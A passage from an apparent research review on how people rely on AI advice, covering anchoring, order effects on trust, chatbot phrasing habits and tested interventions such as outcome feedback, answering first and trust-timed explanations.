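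Rastogi and colleagues' formal definition of anchoring has the same problem. They define it as giving the AI's answer a weight above 1 in Bayes' rule, much like the adjustable weights that Kovach and colleagues fitted to people's guesses about faces. An answer from an AI that is right 85% of the time should shift the log-odds by 1.73, and one from an AI that is right 60% of the time should shift them by 0.41. If a person believes the AI is right 85% of the time and gives its answer a weight of exactly 1, a researcher who assumes 60% will infer a weight of more than 4.

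To tell anchoring from reasonable deference, researchers would have to vary the AI's accuracy between groups and tell each group the truth about it. They could tell one group that the AI's answers are random, as the wheel's numbers were supposed to be. Any movement in that group's estimates towards the AI's answers would then be anchoring. They could tell another group that the AI is right 85% of the time, and anchoring would be any movement beyond what that accuracy justifies. Numerical estimates would suit this test better than pass-or-fail answers, which hide small movements.

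Collins thinks the usual problem is the opposite one, that people depart too much from the AI's answer when the AI is often better than they are. He reanalysed data from a 2018 experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which some participants could change a statistical model's forecasts. When they could adjust each forecast by only a small amount, their changes made no difference to accuracy on average. When they could change ten of the forecasts as much as they liked, their changes made the forecasts less accurate.

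### Staying close to one's own estimate

When people answer before they see the AI's advice, their own answer becomes the starting value. Psychologists measure how far they then move with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 40, hears advice of 60 and settles on 46 has given the advice a weight of 0.3, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it).

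Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger reported in 2000, before AI advisers were common, that people give their own opinion more weight than an adviser's, which they called egocentric discounting. They explained that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. If so, people can discount advice without thinking badly of the adviser.

*The Confidence Equation*, in the Journal of Management Studies, summarises six studies that followed this behaviour over time. Participants estimated companies' credit ratings in 30 rounds spread over three sessions. In each round, they gave a first estimate, received an AI's advice and could revise their estimate. They also got feedback on how accurate they and the AI had been. When the advice was far from their first estimate, they were more likely to revise it, but their final answer was still closer to that first estimate.

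With experience, participants' first estimates moved closer to the AI's advice, and they became more accurate. The weight of advice may not reflect this learning. Suppose someone first estimates 40, the AI says 60 and their final answer is 46. In a later round, after learning from the AI's earlier answers, they start at 54 for a similar company, get the same advice of 60 and settle on 55.8. The weight of advice is 0.3 both times, but the final answer is now about 4 points from the AI's instead of 14.

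Participants responded similarly when the advice came from a human, though they relied on their own estimates slightly more. This suggests that distrust of machines was not the main reason they revised their estimates so little. Full-time employees behaved broadly like the other participants.

Some participants also saw the company's credit score from the previous year, which gave them another possible anchor. They followed the AI more often when that score was close to the AI's advice and went back to their own view when the two conflicted. *When Can AI Reduce Individuals’ Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2022), an earlier report on two of these experiments, found that people depended less on their first estimates when they also saw the previous year's score.

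Following the AI when another source agrees with it can be sensible, since agreement usually makes an answer more likely to be right. But people may also favour whatever fits their existing view. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2021), in *Expl(AI)ned*, showed people how an AI weighed different pieces of information. People revised their own beliefs about which information mattered, but unevenly, which the researchers interpret as confirmation bias. A person with this bias would keep a first estimate even without anchoring on it, because they would discount whatever contradicted it.

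*The Confidence Equation* gives the direction of these effects and not their size, so it does not establish how far participants should have moved. That depends on how accurate they and the AI were. If the errors of the two are unrelated and not biased in either direction, the best weight for the AI is

best weight = *h*² / (*h*² + *a*²)

where *h* is the person's typical error and *a* is the AI's. The table takes a person whose typical error is 10 points and compares the best weight with a weight of 0.3:

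| AI's typical error | Best weight for the AI | Typical error at the best weight | Typical error at a weight of 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.5 | 7.1 | 7.6 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 7.2 |

People lose little accuracy when they discount the advice of an equal. They lose much more when the advice comes from an AI that is twice as accurate as they are, and they would do better to copy its answer without thinking. In the credit studies, participants who moved further towards the AI made smaller errors, as we would expect if most of them moved too little.

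Which answer people might anchor on therefore depends on which comes first. If a designer hides the AI's answer until people have committed to their own, they no longer risk anchoring on the AI's answer but may anchor on their own instead.

### How order can change a belief

A person's impression of how good the AI is builds up over several answers, and is distinct from both the AI's answer and the person's own estimate. If the order of those answers matters, that is the sign that the impression has stuck. Psychologists call it a primacy effect when early evidence counts for more than it should, and a recency effect when late evidence does.

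Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed the standard account of both in *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992). In their belief-adjustment model, the current belief is the anchor, and each new piece of evidence adjusts it:

new belief = old belief + weight × (evidence − reference point)

When people judge whether evidence supports or contradicts a claim, such as "this AI is reliable", the reference point is 0. Evidence runs from −1 to +1, and beliefs run from 0 to 1. The weight of evidence against the claim is *α* × old belief, and the weight of evidence for it is *β* × (1 − old belief), where *α* and *β* are the person's sensitivity to negative and positive evidence. The same negative evidence therefore lowers a high opinion more than a low one.

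If we count a right answer as +1 and a wrong one as −1, the formula becomes simple. A right answer moves the belief a share *β* of the way to 1, and a wrong answer moves it a share *α* of the way to 0. Suppose a person starts at 0.5, is equally sensitive to both, and sees two right and two wrong answers. The result depends on how sensitivity changes along the way:

| Share of the way moved after answers 1 to 4 | Belief if the right answers come first | Belief if the wrong answers come first |
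| --- | --- | --- |
| 30%, 30%, 30%, 30% | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 20%, 17%, 14%, 13% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 40%, 20%, 10%, 5% | 0.65 | 0.35 |

In the top row, sensitivity stays constant and the latest answers dominate. The middle row follows Bayes' rule for a starting belief with a strength of 4, and the order of the answers makes no difference. In the bottom row, sensitivity falls faster than under Bayes' rule, so the first answers dominate and, in this model, the first impression sticks.

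Hogarth and Einhorn expected people to become less sensitive to new evidence over long sequences. They also expected people who report a belief after every piece of evidence to show recency, because each new piece gets its own adjustment. People who give only one judgement at the end of a short, simple sequence should show primacy, because they start from the first piece and adjust once for all the rest. Studies that ask for judgements in different ways could therefore find opposite order effects even if the AI performed identically.

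### First encounters with a system

In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021), 110 students used an AI tool to search 30 cooking videos and decide whether a kitchen's staff were following certain rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. The tool recognised some things well, such as carrots, and others badly, such as pineapples. Half the students began with the four rules that exposed its strengths, and the other half began with the four that exposed its weaknesses.

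Students who saw the tool's strengths first made more mistakes about the rules than those who saw its weaknesses first, but the second group later underestimated how accurately the tool recognised the things it was good at. Order accounted for about 6% of the variation in each result, much less than all other differences between students together. Explanations of the tool's answers did not remove either effect.

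The extra mistakes do not show that a first impression had stuck, because even an ideal user would make such mistakes. Someone who has just seen a tool do well on four rules has good reason to check it less on the fifth, and will then miss errors when the tool gets worse.

The underestimates are better evidence, since every student had worked through all the rules by then. But students searched the videos themselves, so those who saw the tool's weaknesses first may have paid less attention to it later and seen less of its strengths. They ran about as many searches per rule as the others, which counts against this possibility. However, among students who could see explanations, those who saw the weaknesses first reported using the explanations less.

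Other researchers also report that early experiences matter. Nourani and colleagues describe work by Kim and colleagues in which early errors reduced people's reliance on a system, while later errors reduced it only temporarily. In an earlier study by Nourani and colleagues, a bad first impression kept trust low among people who knew the subject, whereas novices adjusted their trust to what they saw. This second result is about trust and may not apply to reliance.

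A larger and more tightly controlled study, *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* by Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, found much less. Its two experiments had 713 participants in total. They saw blurred photographs in which an AI had drawn a box where it had supposedly found a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it.

In one experiment, people placed boxes on 40 photographs with help from an AI that was right on 60% of them. For one group, the AI's accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second. For another it fell from 80% to 40%, and for a third it stayed at 60%. Afterwards, the groups rated the AI's accuracy and trustworthiness almost identically, at 3.06, 3.13 and 3.11 on a seven-point scale. The order made a clear difference only on hard photographs where the AI had misplaced its box. On these, people's final boxes overlapped the AI's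 by 19% in the group where the AI had started badly, and by 24% in the other two groups.

Pesenti and colleagues interpret this as a small primacy effect. But the group with the worsening AI saw most of its misplaced boxes in the second half, after the AI had been doing well, when accepting a doubtful box was more reasonable. The difference may therefore reflect what people had recently seen when they judged each box, rather than an early impression that persisted despite later evidence.

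In the other experiment, the AI was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time in a first session. The researchers then told participants they had updated the AI, and in a second session it was right 60% of the time for everyone. People's agreement with the AI in that session was 0.63, 0.62 and 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the first session had no measurable effect on agreement. It did have a small effect on how accurately people placed the boxes, though the researchers caution that this may be noise. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people reset their expectations when they hear of an update, which is reasonable if the update may have changed the AI's accuracy.

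First impressions may also have had little chance to matter in this task because, at least in the easier cases, people could see in the photograph whether the box was around a face. People who can check each answer directly hardly need an opinion of the AI. The kitchen tool was harder to check because students would have had to watch the videos.

### Early habits with chatbots

Laboratory studies last minutes or days, but people use chatbots for months. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, analysed about 140,000 chat sessions by 7,955 people between April 2023 and May 2024. They separated what people asked for from how they worded it, and compared each session's opening message with the same person's earlier ones.

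People kept bringing new kinds of tasks, at a steady rate of about two for every three sessions. But within about five sessions, regular users had settled on two to four ways of phrasing a request, and they rarely added more. Different users settled on different phrasings, so they were probably not all discovering one best way to ask.

People's wording in their first five sessions also predicted their later wording. Those who had written "please" in those sessions used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. For 13 such words and phrases, people who had used them early were about 6 to 49 times as likely to use them later as people who hadn't. An arbitrary letter of the alphabet, included for comparison, gave a ratio of only 2.2.

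This does not prove that early sessions shape later ones, because polite people say "please" in their first session and in their fiftieth. Zhu and colleagues tried to account for this with a statistical model that gives each user a personal tendency to use each word. But every user either wrote the word early or did not, so the model still compares different people and cannot fully separate an early habit from a lasting personal style. The same difficulty arose with optimists and pessimists in the three-task experiment. Zhu and colleagues say that the logs do not support causal conclusions.

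Users' wording also doesn't show what they believed, since the logs contain no ratings of trust and no record of whether users thought an answer was right. Zhu and colleagues do suggest how wording and belief could be connected. Someone whose vague request produces a mediocre summary may conclude that the chatbot can do no better, and never find out that a different request would have worked. Their bad impression would last because they stopped gathering evidence, even if they correctly weighed the evidence they had.

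Some people's habits loosened when they switched to a new model. In the logs, 246 people had several sessions with GPT-3.5 and then tried GPT-4 when it became available. Their wording changed much more at the switch than it had during their last sessions with GPT-3.5, and about as much as when people first explore a chatbot. As with the updated face detector, a new version seems to prompt people to start afresh, though people who choose to try a new model may be more willing to experiment anyway.

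### When recent outcomes count for more

Some evidence is hard to reconcile with a fixed first impression. In ship-sorting experiments by Strickland and colleagues, students' estimates of the automation's accuracy showed a recency effect, in that they depended strongly on what it had done last.

One explanation is Hogarth and Einhorn's point about the method of asking. Strickland's students moved a slider after every ship, which should favour recent outcomes, while Nourani's students gave their estimates once, after the last rule, which should favour early ones. But Pesenti's participants also rated the AI once at the end, after 40 photographs, and their ratings showed no order effect, so the method of asking cannot fully explain the results.

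The ship-sorting automation's accuracy also changed in most conditions, which is a good reason to give its recent answers more weight. A recency effect is an error only if people have good reason to think the AI has stayed the same. A primacy effect is more clearly an error, because an AI's oldest answers are rarely the best guide to its next one.

### A stuck impression or a slow learner?

A person who still distrusts an AI after a long run of good answers may have a stuck first impression or may be slow to learn. We can tell these apart by reversing the order of the same outcomes. A person with a stuck impression stays too close to what the first few answers suggested, so their final belief depends on the order. Slow learners stay too close to the belief they held before seeing any answers, so they reach the same final belief in either order. This holds for both kinds described earlier,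 the one who counts each answer as half an answer and the one who moves half as far from the starting belief as Bayes' rule requires.

A person's starting belief and early impression can have opposite effects on their opinion of an AI. Jones and colleagues observed high reliance without feedback, which suggests that many people start out expecting a lot of AI. If someone with high expectations sees the AI fail right away, slow learning keeps their opinion of it too high, while a lasting impression of the failure keeps it too low.

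A stuck impression could therefore explain why someone reacts strongly to one error and then fails to recover, which slow learning cannot explain. For example, suppose a person starts with a belief of 0.75, is right 65% of the time alone, and adjusts as in the bottom row of the earlier table, by 40%, 20%, 10%, 5%, halving each time. If the AI's first answer is wrong, the belief drops to 0.45. It never rises above 0.643, however many right answers follow, so this person never delegates again. An ideal user with a strength of 4 would drop to 0.60 and return to 0.67 after one right answer.

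The same person would hardly react to a late error. A wrong answer after nine right ones would lower the belief by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If people abandon AI systems because first impressions stick, early errors should drive them away and late errors should not. Kim and colleagues' finding that late errors had only a temporary effect fits this, but sticky first impressions would not explain why a long-time user leaves after one bad mistake.

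The average slope of 0.52 that Biswas and colleagues measured can't show whether first impressions stick, because it combines early and late answers. Someone whose first impression sticks moves further than Bayes' rule requires at first and not far enough later, and the two can average out to almost any figure. The timing of people's changes is more useful evidence. In *The Belief Update Gate*, the share of reports that changed fell only slightly over the course of a task. It should have fallen much more steeply if impressions usually stuck after one or two answers.

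None of these experiments fully separates slow learning from lasting first impressions. Nourani and colleagues reversed the order but did not record what students believed about the tool before they used it. Pesenti and colleagues found no lasting effect of order on ratings, which is evidence against lasting first impressions in their task, but they did not compare the ratings with a Bayesian benchmark. Biswas and colleagues recorded beliefs before and after every answer. They also placed a fixed number of errors at random within each task, so by chance some participants saw most of the errors early and others saw them late. A direct test would compare these participants' final beliefs on the same task. If the final beliefs matched, slow learning alone could explain why they were wrong. If participants who saw the errors early ended with lower opinions of the AI, first impressions would have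 played a part too.

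## Does removing the supposed cause close the gap?

If people misjudge when to rely on an AI because they keep poor track of its record, showing them the record should help. Researchers can test each cause that Biswas and colleagues propose by changing what people see, or when they see it, and checking whether reliance improves. They have to predict which errors should decrease, because almost any change to an interface makes people follow an AI slightly more or less.

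| Supposed cause | Change that should counteract it | What should follow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under-reaction | A running tally of the AI's right and wrong answers | Estimates move closer to the AI's true accuracy, up for a good AI and down for a poor one |
| Overgeneralisation | The AI's accuracy shown separately for each task | Delegation on one task stops depending on how the AI did on the last one |
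| Anchoring on the AI's answer | Answering before seeing it | People resist more wrong advice but also take less right advice |
| Anchoring on an early impression | The same successes and failures, with the successes first | People rely on the AI more afterwards |

The prediction for the tally is the most distinctive because a tally should move people in opposite directions. If the believer from the earlier example, who starts at 90% with a strength of 10, sees a poor AI get 3 answers out of 10 right, Bayes' rule lowers their belief to 60%. If they move only half as far, they stop at 75%. The sceptic, who starts at 40% with a strength of 4, sees a good AI get 8 out of 10 right and should rise to 69%, but moving half as far leaves them at 54%. If both people are right 65% of the time alone, the believer still delegates and the sceptic still refuses to, although both should switch. A tally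 that people used properly would correct both mistakes, whereas a warning to be careful could help only the believer.

### Why less over-reliance may not mean better judgement

An intervention can work for reasons unrelated to the cause it was meant to remove. Ibrahim and colleagues list three things that influence reliance: how likely people think the AI is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake. For example, a tally of the AI's record might make people doubt themselves by reminding them that they have no such record of their own.

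An intervention may also reduce one error only by increasing the other. In the earlier example, the AI is right in 70 of 100 disagreements. Suppose someone chooses at random when to follow the AI, and a warning makes them follow it 40 times instead of 60. Their over-reliance rate improves from 60% to 40%, but their under-reliance rate rises from 40% to 60% and they get fewer answers right.

The two rates add up to 100% before and after the warning, because the person is still choosing at random. Only a lower sum shows that people have become better at choosing which advice to follow.

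*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) reports preliminary results in which people overrode fewer of an AI's wrong recommendations when they also saw the outcome it predicted. They also overrode fewer of its right recommendations, which offset the effect on accuracy. Accuracy was between 65.5% and 66.9% in all three groups.

Many interventions aim only to make people rely on algorithms more. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 89 effects from 32 experiments on reducing algorithm aversion. The average effect was small (0.23), though changes to the setting in which people use the algorithm had a larger effect (*g* = 0.55). They consider two approaches promising, telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and presenting the task as more objective. Neither approach helps people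 spot a wrong answer, and both could raise reliance on a poor algorithm as easily as on a good one. Neither addresses slow learning, overgeneralisation or anchoring, so their success would not support any of those explanations.

### Tallies and feedback

Biswas and colleagues suggest that an AI could display its recent record, such as how many of its last ten factual answers were correct, and the number of answers that record is based on. They did not test either suggestion. Showing the number of answers matters because a percentage alone could cause a new error. If the AI had given only one answer and it was wrong, its record would be 0%, and someone who took that at face value would lower their opinion of the AI far more than Bayes' rule justifies.

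Accuracy figures do affect how much people say they trust an AI. Ming Yin and colleagues had laypeople predict the outcomes of speed dates with help from a model. *First Impressions* (2026) reports that both the model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed affected their trust. But when Kovach and colleagues told half of their participants how accurate an AI was at judging ages, the information made little difference to how participants used its advice.

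To keep a tally, participants also need to know which answers were right, and in most experiments they never find out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 studies in the first meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. Only 10 had conditions with outcome feedback. The typical study had about 30 questions in one session, with no practice and no feedback.

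In conditions with feedback, people and AI together did slightly better than whichever was better alone (*g* = 0.12, 95% interval −0.28 to 0.34). Without feedback they did slightly worse (*g* = −0.17, interval −0.37 to 0.00). Berger and colleagues call the evidence for a difference tentative. It was stronger in studies where the AI explained its answers:

| Studies with AI explanations | Comparisons | Performance relative to the better of the two alone (*g*) |
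| --- | --- | --- |
| With outcome feedback | 24 | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| Without outcome feedback | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no measurable difference, possibly because people need to see both the explanation and the outcome to learn which kinds of explanation go with right answers. If so, feedback would improve discrimination as well as people's overall estimate of the AI. In three studies with trial-by-trial data, Berger and colleagues found that people came to agree more with a better-performing AI over time, but only when they had informative signals to learn from.

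The comparison is between different studies, and none of the 74 randomly assigned which participants got feedback. The studies with feedback may have used easier tasks or more helpful AIs. The researchers checked the other characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, one at a time, and the effect kept the same direction, but there were only 24 comparisons. Jones and colleagues did randomly assign feedback in one of their puzzle experiments, where it helped people tell good advisers from bad ones.

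Even a large benefit from feedback would be weak evidence of under-reaction, because an ideal user also has to see outcomes to learn. To isolate under-reaction, researchers would have to give everyone the same feedback and show only some of them a tally of it. The tally would add no new evidence, so any improvement would have to come from helping people use what they had already seen.

### Accuracy for each task

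For overgeneralisation, Biswas and colleagues suggest separate reliability indicators for different kinds of task, which they also leave untested. Checking only whether an indicator increases the number of right answers would be a poor test, because the indicator would also help people who never overgeneralise. In their experiment, people who did grammar first had not yet seen the AI do other tasks, but they would still have benefited from learning that it got only 30% of grammar questions right. If overgeneralisation is a large part of the problem, the indicator should help more on the second and third tasks than on the first. It should also remove the effect of task order, so that people who have just seen the AI do well on pictures delegate no more grammar questions than anyone else.

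Other experiments told people how confident the AI was in each answer, which is more specific than its accuracy on a task. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), 72 people who were right 65% of the time on their own worked with an AI that was right 75% of the time. They delegated to it more when its confidence was high, even when they couldn't see its prediction. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who saw the AI's confidence also relied on it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. People in that study liked another design that gave them information for comparing options, but they still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong.

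So people can use a reliability figure when they have one. But these figures varied from answer to answer within a single task, so the experiments tested discrimination. They do not show whether an indicator for each task would stop people from carrying a judgment of the AI over from one task to another.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Unlike tallies and task indicators, answering first has been tested in many experiments. It is one of a group of designs called cognitive forcing, which make people think before they accept advice. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes designs in which people answer and then revise, wait 30 seconds for the AI's answer, or see it only if they ask.

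Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs of this kind with 199 online workers. For each photographed meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The table compares how often people picked the right ingredient when they worked alone, saw the AI's suggestion with a simple explanation, or used a forcing design.

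| Questions | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced how often people followed wrong suggestions, from 64% to 48%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, and a quarter of the scored questions came with wrong advice, which implies that accuracy on the questions with correct advice fell from about 72% to 67%. We would expect both changes if the AI's answer had been an anchor, but also if forcing had simply made people more reluctant to take advice.

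Buçinca and colleagues pooled the forcing designs and found no significant differences among them, so it is unclear whether answering first had any effect beyond that of a delay. In Rastogi and colleagues' first experiment, giving people extra seconds also made them disagree with wrong advice more often, although they saw the AI's answer from the start.

*Who Goes First?* (2022) isolates the effect of when people see the AI's output. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked animal X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output immediately, and eight saw it only after giving a provisional diagnosis. The AI displayed its confidence for each finding and added a red flag if it was 60% or more.

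The flag is a good test of anchoring because it adds no information to the number beside it. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of findings just below the cutoff and 48% of those just above it. Radiologists who answered before seeing it reported 25% and 40%. Some of the rise must reflect the X-rays themselves, since findings with higher confidence are more often real, but the steeper rise in the first group suggests that the flag influenced those radiologists. The flag may have drawn their attention to some of the 33 findings rather than anchored their judgement. The extra influence was mostly on findings that were not critical to the animal's health, where the radiologists may have been making less effort.

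For findings on which radiologists usually agree, participants who answered first were right more often than the other group when the AI was wrong (66% vs. 62%) and less often when it was right (94% vs. 96%). Across all findings, they were right 90% of the time and the other group 91%. With so few participants, all these differences could be due to chance.

Answering first also seems to have created the opposite problem, too little reliance on the AI. After seeing the AI's output, the radiologists changed only about 5% of the diagnoses that had disagreed with it. The AI was right on 94% of findings and the radiologists on about 90%, which implies the AI was right in roughly two-thirds of the disagreements. The radiologists would probably have been more accurate if they had changed their minds much more often.

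Wrong advice similarly worsened legal judgements. In two experiments reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, people judged cases from testimonies and received an AI's assessment either before or after giving a verdict. When the assessment was wrong, verdicts given before it fitted the testimonies better than verdicts given after it. When it was right, seeing it before the verdict appeared to help in the first experiment, but the larger second experiment found no significant difference. This comparison shows that wrong advice influences people, but not that answering first protects them, because it uses the verdicts people gave before seeing the advice rather than their final ones.

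If answering first helps with some questions and harms with others, it might work best when people use it selectively. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, had people predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant answered 20 questions alone. A program inferred the rules they seemed to be using, and participants could correct those rules. The program then used the rules to estimate how likely each participant was to be right on each new question. One group answered first only when this estimate was higher than the AI's chance of being right.

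| Group | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| No AI | 72.1% |
| AI with its confidence | 72.0% |
| AI with both estimates displayed | 75.8% |
| Answering first when likelier to be right than the AI | 76.7% |

The AI alone was right 70% of the time. People who answered first agreed with wrong advice less often than those who saw only the AI's confidence, with no measurable loss when the advice was right. This is better than a general shift away from the AI.

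This is weak support for anchoring, however, because people who simply saw both estimates did nearly as well without any change in the order. Ma and colleagues gave participants an estimate of their own chance of being right on each question, which people normally lack, and this may explain most of the gain. No group answered first on every question, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the order from the effect of choosing when to use it.

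### Practice at finding the AI's mistakes

If users misjudge an AI because they have never looked closely at its answers, an exercise in finding its errors should help. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested this with 234 people who had to spot fake hotel reviews. An AI gave advice and highlighted the ten words that most influenced that advice. Participants judged ten reviews, did an exercise, and judged ten more. The AI was right on 80% of the reviews in each set.

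Three groups did a debugging exercise in between. They examined eight pieces of advice, marked each as right or wrong, corrected the highlighted words and then learned what they had missed. A control group judged eight ordinary reviews without feedback. The researchers expected the debugging groups to estimate the AI's accuracy better and to rely on it more appropriately.

| Debugging groups | Before | After |
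| --- | --- | --- |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 34% | 28% |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Correct | 67% | 63% |

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, the two parts of appropriate reliance, both fell. If people had only become more cautious, relative self-reliance should have risen. The sum of the two dropped from 1.02, about what random switching would give, to 0.91, so there was no sign that the exercise improved discrimination.

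Some of the decline may have been reasonable. The AI was right on only four of the eight exercise questions, because the researchers wanted to encourage critical thinking without revealing the AI's true accuracy. A participant who took those eight as typical had good reason to rely on it less. But averaged over all groups, participants thought the AI had been right on 5.8 of the ten reviews both before and after, when the true figure was 8. He and colleagues suggest that the exercise may instead have made the highlighted words seem less convincing.

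The exercise may not have caused the decline. Changes in reliance did not differ significantly across the groups, so tiredness or a general drift could have contributed.

The study also tested early impressions by showing the three debugging groups the same eight questions in different orders. Among people who saw the AI's worst examples first, switching fell from 39% to 29%. A bad first impression is a likely reason, according to He and colleagues, who advise designers not to begin with an AI's weaknesses. The advice is plausible, but the experiment does little to support it because the order made no significant difference.

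### Explanations timed to a user's trust

The most encouraging results come from an intervention that changes with the user's trust. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, had laypeople answer school science questions and doctors diagnose patients from lists of symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, gave a final answer, and learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

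Trust strongly predicted what people did when they next disagreed with the AI. Doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, but 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low, but 40% otherwise. Srinivasan and Thomason interpret this as evidence that extreme levels of trust impair people's judgement, but anyone who follows advice more often will accept more wrong advice and reject less right advice, even if they are just as good at telling the two apart.

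They then varied what the AI added to its answer. When trust was 4 or lower, some participants also saw a short explanation supporting the answer. When trust was above 8, some saw a counter-explanation, giving reasons why the answer might be wrong. The ranges in the table cover laypeople with a well-calibrated AI, laypeople with an overconfident one, and doctors:

| Intervention | Error it targets | Over-reliance and under-reliance combined | Accuracy |
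| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supporting explanation when trust was low | Under-reliance down 13–31% | Down 9–38% | Up 10–19% |
| Counter-explanation when trust was high | Over-reliance down 10–23% | Down 19–36% | Up 8–20% |

The paper's headline figures, 38% less inappropriate reliance and 20% better accuracy, are the highest values in these ranges. They apply only to problems where the person and the AI had first disagreed and trust was very low or very high. In two of the three settings, the researchers also gave some people both kinds of explanation, depending on their trust. These people were the most accurate and had the least inappropriate reliance across all disagreements, including those at moderate trust.

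The sum of the two error rates fell, so the change was more than a shift towards or away from the AI. The sum also fell when a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, replaced the simulated AI. In moments of low or high trust, it went from 83.5% to 68.2%, and accuracy rose from 58.4% to 67.8%. Each group had only 30 people, and an explanation can influence a person's later trust, so the moments of low and high trust in the two groups may not be fully comparable.

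The explanations gave people reasons to reconsider one answer but did not correct anyone's view of the AI's record. Reconsidering might help whether their trust came from slow learning, a stuck first impression or a few recent results, so none of this shows why their trust was too high or too low to begin with. Supporting explanations also came with a 15-second wait before people could give a final answer, so some of the benefit may have come from the delay.

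A separate experiment tested delays without explanations. Making people wait 10 seconds after seeing the AI's answer reduced over-reliance when trust was high, but when trust was low, a 10-second message before the answer, saying that the AI was thinking, did not help. The timing of explanations also mattered, since showing supporting explanations on every problem brought no similar gains and made doctors less accurate.

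An AI that adapts to its user's trust needs an estimate of that trust, and outside an experiment few people will rate their trust after every answer. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to predict these ratings from the earlier interaction, using information such as whether the AI had recently been right and how confident it had been. Their best method's predictions had a correlation of only 0.51 with reported trust, and no method reliably identified the moments when trust was very low or very high.
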